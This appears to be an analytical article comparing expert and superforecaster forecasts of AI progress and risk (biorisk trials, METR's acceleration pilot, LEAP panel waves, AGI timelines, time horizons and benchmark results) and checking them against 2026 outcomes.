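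Parry and colleagues also asked respondents to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. The median forecast of outbreak risk was 0.3% if about 5% of novices with language models succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did. These forecasts imply that a success rate of 5% instead of 25% should cut the estimated risk by more than half. After a similarly disappointing result in the original trial, the forecast fell by a third. The comparison is loose because the conditional forecasts are about a future trial, but it suggests that respondents revised their forecasts in the right direction, though somewhat less than their conditional forecasts implied.

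Forecasters had thus underestimated how soon AI would match virologists on a test and overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. This makes the original jump from 0.3% to 1.5% look too large in hindsight. People who expected the milestone in the 2030s may have assumed that AI would by then be better at everything else too, including guiding a novice through practical work. AI reached the milestone in 2025 without much of that wider improvement. But the trial tested only models from mid-2025. After seeing its result, the median respondent expected 7% of novices with language models to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat, which is a very slow rise given that AI had just reached a milestone years early.

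### Faster AI research and its effects

The experts in the other study, a pilot that METR published in August 2025, were much closer to the AI debate. METR and the institute recruited 10 superforecasters and eight experts who had experience in technical AI research or in forecasting AI progress. One expert had a doctorate in computer science, another had a relevant master's degree, and three more had done machine learning research. Unlike most AI researchers, all eight had some experience forecasting AI trends.

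The researchers wanted to know whether AI that could do AI research would greatly speed up AI progress, and how that would affect society. They measured progress by effective compute, which accounts for both computing power and better algorithms. Its growth is how much more computing power developers would have needed to match a newer model using older methods. If a new model uses twice the computing power, and its algorithms need half as much power for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold.

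The acceleration scenario required effective compute to grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. A year's worth of the earlier progress would then take four months. This condition is more demanding than "three times faster" may suggest, because tripling the pace cubes the yearly growth factor. If effective compute had grown fourfold every year, it would have grown about 4,100-fold (4⁶) over the six years, and matching that in two years would take 64-fold growth a year.

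Participants forecast this acceleration with and without assuming that AI had reached certain milestones in research. They also forecast four extreme social events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19.

| Forecast | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
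| The same, if AI beats human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of the four extreme social events, with no assumption about acceleration | above 18% | below 0.5% |

Assuming that AI had become competitive with people on month-long projects changed the superforecasters' forecasts a lot but barely changed the experts', which narrowed the gap between the groups from 12 percentage points to 2.5. METR concluded that seeing whether AI reaches this milestone would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration.

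That conclusion depends on AI succeeding. Suppose both groups gave it a 25% chance of success. If AI failed, a superforecaster with the median views would have to drop to 4.7% to be consistent, while the median expert would stay at 19.8%, widening the difference to about 15 points. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives an expected difference of 12 points, the same as at the start. When two people agree on how likely a milestone is, and one of them would be more worried whether or not it happens, they cannot expect the result to bring their forecasts closer on average. A milestone can still be useful, because it shows what would have to happen for the two groups to agree.

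Both groups thought they would learn little if AI beat people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take about a day, because many participants already expected this to happen by 2027. One participant also suspected that developers would train their models for such a test, even if unintentionally, so good scores would not carry over to other work. The groups again disagreed about the effect of a much stronger milestone, a panel of experts agreeing that AI could replace human researchers. In that case, the AI experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained far more doubtful.

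The experts' forecasts of the social effects were at least 36 times as high as the superforecasters'. When they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, both groups raised their forecasts by similar proportions, so the ratio between them hardly changed while the difference in percentage points grew.

The groups may have disagreed partly because they pictured different things. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and expected AGI to cause huge changes in energy use. The superforecasters were split on whether the acceleration implied AGI. They also doubted that AGI would change energy use so much or cause a disaster like COVID-19, because they expected technical and physical obstacles to slow AGI's effects and people to intervene. The sceptics in the 2023 study gave similar reasons for expecting slow change. A better definition of acceleration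 could clarify whether it implies AGI, but wouldn't resolve the disagreement about what AGI would do.

In the biological study, by contrast, superforecasters and experts gave similar forecasts for when AI would reach the milestones and how much more dangerous the world would then be. So superforecasters do not always see less danger than experts do. One likely reason is that the biologists had no special commitment to a view about AI's future, while METR's experts had experience forecasting where AI was heading. The outcome was also more familiar. Forecasters can start from how often epidemics have occurred, but the world's energy use has never doubled or halved in a year.

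IFP, an American think tank, was also uncertain about the consequences. In a 2026 report, it found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but judged that people understand far less about how much that automation would speed up AI and what risks it would bring.

### How much such small groups can show

The median of eight forecasts is the average of the middle two. Suppose eight experts gave 2%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 25%, 40%, 60% and 80%, for a median of 20%. If the person at 15% had said 5% and the person at 25% had said 10%, the median would fall by half, to 10%. METR warns that some of its medians are fragile for this reason, since participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on several questions.

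If the eight experts were a random sample from a larger group, each answer would have an even chance of falling above or below that group's median, so the median would lie between the second-lowest and second-highest answers about 93% of the time. In the invented example, that range runs from 5% to 60%. METR's experts were not a random sample, so even this range understates the uncertainty.

The difference between 20% and 8% on acceleration could therefore easily be due to who happened to take part, and so could the fact that it nearly disappeared when participants assumed success on month-long projects. The disagreement about social effects is more credible because it is much larger and fits the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters and AI experts also disagreed about what would happen after AGI arrived. But the pilot cannot show whether the typical AI expert would give a sudden doubling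 of energy use a probability anywhere near 18%.

The biological study had more participants but a similar weakness. Its 46 experts came from particular laboratories, workshops and think tanks, and a median can hide wide disagreement. In the later survey, the median outbreak forecast was 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more, so the middle half of the forecasts covered a 200-fold range.

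### AI research on the larger panel

LEAP's much larger panel answered questions about AI research in its fourth wave, from 20 November to 20 December 2025. According to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute designed the wave around the idea that AI could improve AI and set off an explosion of capabilities. The main questions were about signs that this was under way, such as coding scores, hiring and data centres. They did not repeat the pilot's questions about a threefold acceleration or extreme social events.

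The two groups mostly gave similar forecasts. Where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress.

| Forecast | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide capacity of very large data centres, end of 2030 | 92 gigawatts | 86 gigawatts |
| Share of new hires at the top 15 technology companies with up to one year's experience, end of 2040 | 7.8% | 10% |
| Year by whose end three companies with five or fewer full-time employees are as likely as not to have reported valuations of \$10 billion or more each | 2032 | 2033 |

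In 2024 the world had 36 gigawatts of such data centres, so both groups expected capacity to more than double in six years. The difference between their forecasts was not statistically significant. The share of inexperienced new hires was about 7% at the time of the survey, down from 15% in 2023. Some respondents blamed AI for the low figure, while others pointed to the wider economy. The superforecasters expected a slightly stronger recovery. The median forecaster in both groups gave a 5% chance that three tiny companies worth \$10 billion would exist by the end of 2027.

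AI also quickly overtook another forecast from this wave. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the problems on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming tasks, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader commenting on the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers. Earlier models had already solved three of the problems between them, though none had solved more than one. The jump in ability was therefore probably smaller than it looks from the scores, but AI still took only weeks to reach a level that the median expert had expected to take five years. Superforecasters typically gave lower forecasts on AI than the experts did, but a quarter of them expected a score of at least 60% by 2030.

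LEAP's larger panel thus gives some support to the pilot's finding that experts and superforecasters are not far apart on the pace of AI progress, although it used different measures. It does not test their much larger disagreement about extreme social effects. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about the pace of progress again in the eighth wave, which collected forecasts of METR's time horizons (how long a task AI can complete). In the ninth, it asked about the dangers, collecting forecasts of catastrophe under slow and rapid progress.

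Forecasters in the fourth wave often had different reasons even when their numbers agreed. The median expert expected top AI companies to be worth \$20 million per employee by the end of 2030, up from \$14.2 million in late 2025. Some forecasters attributed high valuations and the rush to build data centres to a bubble. Others thought that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, would let companies earn far more without hiring more people. A crash in AI shares would confirm the first group's view and surprise the second, so two people with the same forecast could react to it in opposite ways. Conditional questions would reveal that difference before any crash happened.

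## The same panelists asked twice, in 2025 and 2026

LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, repeated the 2025 question about how much AI will have affected society by the end of 2040. The experts raised their forecasts a little, the superforecasters raised theirs about twice as much, and the gap between the groups fell by about half.

### The scale

Both times, panelists used the Technological Richter Scale. The statistician Nate Silver proposed it in the book *On the Edge* to rank technologies by their effect on society, as the Richter scale ranks earthquakes. Each panelist divided 100% among six levels.

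| Level | Technology of the... | Effect | Examples given to panelists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | month | Sells well and matters in its own category | A leading brand of windscreen wipers |
| 6 | year | Disrupts its field, with some effects beyond it | The video recorder |
| 7 | decade | Measurably affects daily life | Credit cards, social media |
| 8 | century | Disrupts society broadly | Electricity, cars |
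| 9 | millennium | Alters the course of human history | Agriculture, the wheel, the Industrial Revolution |
| 10 | epoch | Alters the fate of the planet | The rise of humans |

Nobody will score these forecasts as right or wrong. Murphy and colleagues told panelists in 2025 that the question was too subjective to resolve, so they could not pay for accuracy and instead offered ten \$200 prizes for thoughtful rationales.

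However, the question is well suited to being asked twice. The impact that someone expects AI to have had by 2040 does not shrink as 2040 approaches, unlike the risk of a disaster before a fixed date, so anyone whose expectations about AI had not changed would have had no reason to change their answer.

### Turning probabilities into one number

To compare the two waves, the institute calculated each person's expected level, which is the average of the levels weighted by their probabilities:

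*E* = 5*p*₅ + 6*p*₆ + 7*p*₇ + 8*p*₈ + 9*p*₉ + 10*p*₁₀

Suppose someone gives 5% to level 6, 25% to level 7, 40% to level 8, 20% to level 9 and 10% to level 10. Their expected level is 0.30 + 1.75 + 3.20 + 1.80 + 1.00 = 8.05. If they then move ten percentage points from level 7 to level 9, their expected level rises by 0.2 to 8.25.

The scale is roughly logarithmic, so a change of 0.2 is larger than it looks. A technology of the century is ten times as rare as a technology of the decade, and a technology of the millennium is ten times rarer again. On this reading, level 7.5 means a technology that comes along about once in 32 years, and level 7.7 means one that comes along about once in 50.

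The expected level also doesn't show how uncertain a forecast is. Someone who is certain that AI will matter as much as electricity (level 8) has the same expected level as someone who thinks it is equally likely to matter about as much as the video recorder (level 6) or as much as the rise of humans (level 10).

### How far each group moved

The table gives the average expected levels that the Forecasting Research Institute reports for matched participants, including the 264 experts and superforecasters.

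| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| US public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |
| Gap between experts and superforecasters | 0.36 | 0.17 | −0.19 |

Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average forecast rose from a once-in-72-years technology to a once-in-115-years one, and the superforecasters' rose from once in 32 years to once in 78. This put the superforecasters almost exactly where the experts had been in summer 2025. The ratio of the experts' average to the superforecasters' fell from about 2.3 to about 1.5.

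The superforecasters also moved away from the public. In 2025 their average was roughly midway between the public's and the experts'. Nine months later their distance from the public had doubled, from 0.32 to 0.64.

The level that panelists thought most likely also shifted. Among matched experts, the share who chose level 8 rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice moved from level 7, which 38% chose in 2025, to level 8, which 43% chose in 2026. Fewer than 38% of superforecasters had chosen level 8 in 2025.

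About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. The last two groups were similar in size, so unless those who raised their forecasts made much larger changes than those who lowered them, most of the average increase came from small revisions.

The average expert's probability that AI would reach at least level 8 rose from 63% in 2025 to 70% in 2026, and the probability that it would reach at least level 9 rose from 32% to 35%. The 2025 figures include experts who did not answer again in 2026, so this comparison is less exact than the one in the table. It suggests that experts became more confident that AI would matter at least as much as electricity, but only slightly more inclined to expect another Industrial Revolution.

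The superforecasters gave probabilities very similar to the experts' in 2026: 34% for level 8 (the experts gave 35%), 23% for level 9 (24%) and 8.5% for level 10 (11%).

### Could the narrowing be chance?

The institute's summary does not give a margin of error for these changes or the number of superforecasters among the 264 panelists. The panel began with 60 superforecasters, so the 264 very likely included no more than 60 of them and at least 200 experts.

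A rough calculation is still possible. If individual changes follow a bell curve, the shares of people who rose or fell by more than one level imply a standard deviation of about 0.9 levels. Suppose 50 of the matched participants were superforecasters and 214 were experts, and that changes varied equally in both groups. The 95% ranges would then be:

| Change | Estimate | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|
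| Rise among experts | 0.20 | 0.08 to 0.32 |
| Rise among superforecasters | 0.39 | 0.14 to 0.64 |
| Narrowing of the gap | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.47 |

Both groups' forecasts very probably rose. It is less certain that the gap between them narrowed, because the range for that estimate includes zero. The estimate is the difference between two changes, one of which comes from a small group.

News about AI may not have caused the whole increase. LEAP had been surveying these people about AI roughly every month, and regular surveys could make anyone take a subject more seriously. Members of the public also answered the surveys and hardly changed their forecasts, which is some evidence against this explanation. But they spent about a third as long on each early survey as the superforecasters did, so the surveys may have affected them less.

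Superforecasters may also have learned from the experts. The institute published the first wave's results in November 2025, and a superforecaster who saw that experts expected a larger impact could reasonably have moved their own forecast closer to the experts'. This would be a real change of mind, but not independent evidence that the experts were right.

Finally, there were only 264 matched participants, about two-thirds as many as the 399 experts and superforecasters who took part in the first three waves. If people who lost interest in AI were more likely to leave, the remaining group would show a larger increase than the original panel would have.

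### Reasons for moving or staying

The institute's summary of the eighth wave does not explain why individuals changed their forecasts, but the rationales Murphy and colleagues collected in 2025 show what panelists thought the answer depended on, and so which developments might have led them to revise.

Experts who expected a very large impact thought AI differed from earlier technologies because it adds to human intelligence and would eventually surpass it. They pointed to how quickly companies were adopting it and expected AI to help improve AI. One thought it could replace human labour in most fields and force societies into a new economic model.

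Those who expected less doubted that the recent pace would last. One argued that the top levels need sustained exponential growth, while natural growth, such as that of bacteria, eventually plateaus. Another pointed to regulation and physical bottlenecks, and asked how AI would provide things people want, such as better and cheaper healthcare.

One expert who favoured level 8 thought investment had already made level 7 certain, and that level 9 was possible if progress continued at its current rate. Nine more months of rapid progress would give someone with this view a good reason to raise their forecast a little.

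Other views were much less sensitive to such news. To explain why they expected slower change than the heads of AI companies did, one expert argued that bottlenecks do more harm as everything around them speeds up. If world shipping grew dramatically, for example, a bottleneck in the Suez Canal would do far more damage. Someone who accepts this argument can watch AI improve quickly and still expect the same impact by 2040. This may partly explain why three-quarters of participants stayed within one level.

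Panelists also drew opposite conclusions from the same history. When asked about the pace of progress up to 2030, one expert saw nothing in the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release to justify expecting rapid progress over the next five. Another called the previous three years of progress "qualitatively immense" and thought highly autonomous systems could follow. Another nine months of evidence was unlikely to resolve this disagreement.

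### A large impact can be good or bad

The scale measures the size of AI's impact, so a person who expects AI to cure most diseases and a person who expects it to cause a catastrophe could both choose level 10. In the same wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether AI would be good or bad for the United States over the next 20 years.

| Forecast for the next 20 years | Experts | Superforecasters | US public |
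|---|---|---|---|
| AI's overall impact on the US will be somewhat or very positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| AI will make people better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| AI will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

Superforecasters thus expected a slightly smaller impact than experts, but were more likely to expect a good one. Even if the two groups agreed about the size of AI's impact, they could still disagree about its dangers.

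### The dispute over "rapid progress"

In the first wave, panelists were also asked about the pace of AI progress up to the end of 2030. They read several pages describing three scenarios. An ability counted only if AI was about as reliable as a human professional and cost no more than that person's pay.

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI can do about half of freelance jobs that take an experienced person 8 hours | AI can do almost all freelance jobs of up to 5 days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
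| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that a mainstream publisher would release after normal editing | Novels worthy of a Pulitzer or Booker Prize |
| Research | Literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student | Rapid improvements to existing technology, with human assistants | Years of research in days, weeks or months |
| Household robots | Slowly make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, with occasional help | Do these jobs in any US home as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing too |

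In a survey that Murphy and colleagues reported in November 2025, experts estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. Murphy and colleagues reported these figures as the chances of each scenario, which the survey had not asked for.

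titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, explained why this matters. The report had mixed up three questions:

- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common answer?
- What share of the panel will answer "rapid"?

The survey asked for the share, a footnote described the question as being about the most common answer, and the main text presented the results as the chance of rapid progress.

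The three answers can differ even for someone who reasons perfectly. In titotal's example, a person sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. They think the panel would have a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress had been rapid, and a 20% chance if it had not. The overall chance of the panel choosing "rapid" is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%.

The best forecast of a share also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose someone with the same 23% belief expects 80% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 10% if it is not. The institute scored answers by squared error, so this person's best forecast is the probability-weighted average, 26%. Under absolute error, the best forecast would be 10%, the more likely of the two results.

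The published 23% is not very informative by itself, because the belief in rapid progress it implies also depends on two other shares. If *a* is the share expected to choose "rapid" after rapid progress, and *b* is the share expected to choose it otherwise, the implied belief is (23% − *b*)/(*a* − *b*).

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it is not | Implied chance of rapid progress |
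|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 70% | 5% | 28% |

Many panelists probably didn't make such calculations. One superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and titotal suspects that many others gave their own probability of rapid progress instead. If so, the original description of the results would be roughly right, but nobody can tell how many people answered which question.

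The average member of the public gave "rapid" 26%, more than the experts' 23%, even though the public expected less progress on most other questions and a smaller impact on society. This may be because people who were unsure what the question meant divided their answers more evenly among the three options, which would pull each option's average towards a third.

The institute corrected the report, which now gives the 23% as the share of panelists whom the average expert expects to choose "rapid". It also defended the design, arguing that a forecast of the panel's answers can be scored in 2030, while people may never agree on which scenario came true. Karger added that predicting other people's answers helps separate a stubborn panelist's own opinion from what the panel will conclude. He also said the report's five main findings each rested on several pieces of evidence, so this question had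 little effect on them.

titotal accepted that the other findings stood, but replied that one number cannot separate a person's view of AI from their view of the panel. Someone who trusts the panel and thinks rapid progress as likely as not could answer 50%, and so could someone who thinks the panel will answer at random. titotal proposed asking directly for the chance of each scenario, then adding questions about the panel that the institute could score. This would keep the incentive for accuracy and also reveal what people believe about AI, at the cost of a longer survey.

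A commenter on titotal's post raised a separate objection, that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress. Forecasters on Metaculus, for example, did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. Panelists who expected less progress than the slow scenario described had no lower option, and the name "slow" may have made substantial progress seem like the minimum. The survey asked only for the best match, so these panelists could still choose "slow", but their answers would look the same as those of people who expected exactly what the scenario described.

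In the eighth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the rapid scenario would arrive, instead of repeating the question about 2030. Its summary of the wave does not give the results. Because the questions differ, the answers from the two waves cannot be compared to see whether the same people came to expect faster progress. The institute used the scenarios again in the ninth wave, when it asked for forecasts of catastrophe assuming slow or rapid progress.

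### When the panel expects AGI

The eighth wave's other major question about timing concerned AGI. The impact question was the first that LEAP had ever repeated, so the panel had no earlier AGI forecasts to update, even though the Forecasting Research Institute titled its summary of the wave *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The AGI answers show where the two groups stood in spring 2026, but not how much their forecasts had changed.

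The institute defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks they do.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

This standard is demanding because a single occupation in which AI falls short is enough to rule out AGI. A footnote in the same summary instead defines AGI as AI that outperforms the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a higher bar than the 90th percentile, but this definition does not require success in every occupation and sets no limit on cost.

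Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that AGI exists. They then forecast the year this would happen, assuming that it would. As with the disputed question from 2025, the answers depend partly on what people expect the panel to say. This time, however, the institute asked for the probability of a majority instead of the size of a vote.

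The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median forecast for its arrival was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The experts gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

These years are easy to misread, because they leave out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. To include it, multiply each probability by 0.8. Someone who held all the median expert's views would give AGI these chances:

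| By the end of | Assuming AGI before 2100 | Without that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

This person's forecast probability of AGI passes 50% some time between 2050 and 2065, or around 2057 if it rises steadily between those dates. The median superforecaster's views imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2047.

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of Bostrom affirming AGI by 2050 at 20.5%, and AI experts put it at 46%. These figures can't reliably show whether superforecasters have since doubled their forecast and caught up with the experts, because the people, the definition and the judge were all different, and only five AI experts answered the 2022 question.

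Superforecasters still expected AI to have a slightly smaller impact by 2040 than the experts did, but there is no sign that this was because they thought AGI would take longer to arrive. Their median date for AGI was three years earlier than the experts', and they expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks reliably two years sooner. The three-year difference is too small to mean much, given that the median expert's own range runs from 2039 to 2065.

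## Near-term forecasts from the panel checked against 2026 results

Forecasts of AGI in 2047 or 2050 will take decades to check, but LEAP's panelists also forecast what AI would do within one to five years. They knew more than the forecasters of 2022, who had underestimated AI's scores on tests of mathematics and reading. By LEAP's second wave, AI systems had already achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yet in software, mathematics and forecasting, AI in 2026 mostly exceeded the panel's median forecasts, sometimes reaching the forecast levels years early.

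Checking forecasts early tends to make forecasters look as if they underestimated AI progress. Results in 2026 can show that a forecast of 75% on a test by 2030 was too low, but only results in 2030 can show that it was too high. A review of long-range forecasts after one year will therefore find more that were too low than too high, even if the errors are balanced overall. So a forecast that AI beat by four years is much stronger evidence of underestimation than one it beat by a few months.

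### Software tasks at 80% success

In the eighth wave (April and May 2026), panelists answered two questions about AI's progress on METR's software tasks. Both questions used the 80% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes four times out of five, and the answers depend on METR's measurements.

| Forecast | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Public's median |
|---|---|---|---|
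| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year by which a model completes eight-hour tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes, as the Forecasting Research Institute noted in its summary. That increase was about five-sixths of the rise that the median expert expected by the end of December.

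METR also publishes a 50% time horizon, which is much longer and easy to confuse with the 80% one. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers first estimate how long each task takes a skilled person. For each model, they then fit a curve that shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* is the steepness of the curve, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

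1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

The 80% horizon is then *h* divided by 4^(1/*β*). A model with a flat curve fails some short tasks and completes some long ones, so its two horizons are far apart. Claude Opus 4.5 set a record in late 2025 with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*. An earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had a longer 80% horizon of 32 minutes.

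*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that public models have a time horizon of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. This horizon is measured at a 50% success rate, so it cannot settle the panel's questions. If a model with a 27-hour horizon had a success curve as flat as Opus 4.5's, its 80% horizon would be about 2.5 hours. It would need a curve about twice as steep to reach eight hours at 80%.

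The May result of 3 hours 6 minutes is therefore the most reliable one to compare with the forecasts, but indirect estimates exist for later models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons estimated from other benchmark scores with figures for real work inside two AI companies. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives the real-work figures as 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google, which makes the estimated METR horizons about nine hours and six hours respectively. If these estimates are roughly right, both groups' forecasts for the end of 2026 were about half as long as they should have been, and AI may already be close to the eight-hour mark that superforecasters expected in 2028 and experts in 2030.

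### The growth rate behind the forecasts

The horizon would have to double about every seven months to go from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December. The superforecasters' 3.5 hours implies almost the same rate. That rate is close to the long-run trend from 2019 to 2025, but progress had sped up since 2024. Kinniment and colleagues put the recent doubling time at about 3.6 months, which would take a 1.5-hour horizon to 7.6 hours by the end of the year. The panel's medians therefore look like a forecast that progress would slow to its earlier pace.

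The experts' medians rise from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours at the end of 2030, which implies a doubling every 39 months. The superforecasters' medians imply a doubling every 20 months. Both groups seem to have expected a sharp slowdown, and the experts a sharper one, though these figures combine medians from separate questions and may not describe any one panelist's view. Some panelists may also have doubted that METR could keep making tasks long enough to measure the best models. In May, METR warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

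Forecasters who followed these measurements closely also had trouble. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who was working at METR soon afterwards, forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By March this already looked too low, as Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours and had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. Cotra's new guess was over 100 hours. METR's figure of up to 27 hours in November is much closer to the January forecast. The comparison is loose because the new tasks are harder, but it suggests that forecasters can overcorrect after a surprise.

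### How much a time horizon means

The difference between 3.4 and 3.5 hours means little, because the horizons are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the estimates of how long people take to do the tasks. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Mythos Preview's horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes could then be anywhere from 1.3 to 7.1 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the evidence that the panel underestimated the rate of growth is better than the evidence about any single horizon.

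The same multiple can also be harder to achieve at some time horizons than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The panel's forecasts started from 1.5 hours, beyond this range, so the rise to 3 hours in May was real progress and not a product of the scale.

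Naam's comparison raises a larger doubt about what the benchmark measures. METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers a computer can check, while work inside a company is messier. In November, METR tested open-ended work by asking models to design AI evaluations. According to Faisal, METR's staff judged none of the designs good enough to use, although the best model came close. Panelists who expected AI to do well on tests but to change work slowly could therefore have forecast METR's benchmark badly and still be right about the economy.

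### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of mathematics problems of the kind that might take a doctoral student several days. In the summer of 2025, the median expert expected the best AI score at the end of 2030 to be 75%, and the median member of the public 50%. In the panel's early waves, superforecasters mostly agreed with experts. Murphy and colleagues counted a score of at least 90% on the benchmark's first three tiers of difficulty as saturation, meaning the test has little room left to measure progress. Only 23% of experts gave a central forecast that high for 2030.

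AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). More than three-quarters of the experts had therefore set their central forecast for 2030 below a score that AI reached in 2026. Todd, a writer who joined the panel in August 2025 and has long argued that AGI could come soon, had forecast 32% for the end of 2026. That was higher than most panelists' forecasts but only about a third of the September score.

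Todd attributes part of the error to how people extrapolate test scores. If AI's score on a test rises from 2% to 4% in one period, a forecaster might expect it to rise from 10% to 12% in a later one. Todd argues that 10% to 20% is the better guess, because low scores tend to multiply rather than grow by a fixed amount. This pattern can't hold near the top of the scale, since a score above 50% can't double, but in 2025 scores still had much room to rise.

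The other part of the error came from misjudging the trend. AI progress sped up in 2024 and the faster pace continued, but in early 2025 forecasters could not tell whether it would last. Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, which would have been sensible if both had been equally likely to continue.

### A Millennium Prize Problem

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a prize for solving each of seven famous unsolved problems. People had solved only one by August 2025, when LEAP asked in its second wave for the chance that AI would solve another or "substantially assist" in solving it. The median expert said 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. LEAP's report on the wave describes the superforecasters' and the public's answers as largely similar.

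On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, found with the company's model Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In September OpenAI had already published an AI solution to another of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. AI had therefore twice done something that the median expert had given a 10% chance of happening by 2027.

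If the event happens, the median expert's Brier penalty would be 0.81 for the 2027 forecast, 0.64 for 2030 and 0.16 for 2040. A forecast of 50% for each date would have a penalty of 0.25 each time. One such event does not prove that the forecasters were badly wrong, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. The FrontierMath miss makes bad luck a less likely explanation. But both results depended on how fast AI would improve at mathematics, so together they are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than two independent misses would be.

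Whether the forecast event has formally happened depends on the question's wording. The resolution criteria required a contribution that people would probably not have managed without AI, and panelists who gave low forecasts tended to read this strictly. The Riemann proof seems to meet even a strict reading, since by Alpöge's account Claude had pulled far ahead by the end. However, the prize rules require at least two years to pass after publication before the institute can make an award, and many sceptical panelists thought this nearly ruled out 2027 and 2030. If they were forecasting the award, a 10% chance by 2027 was generous. An award for the Riemann proof could come in late 2028 at the earliest. The only award so far came more than seven years after the solution, and a similar delay would put this one past 2033.

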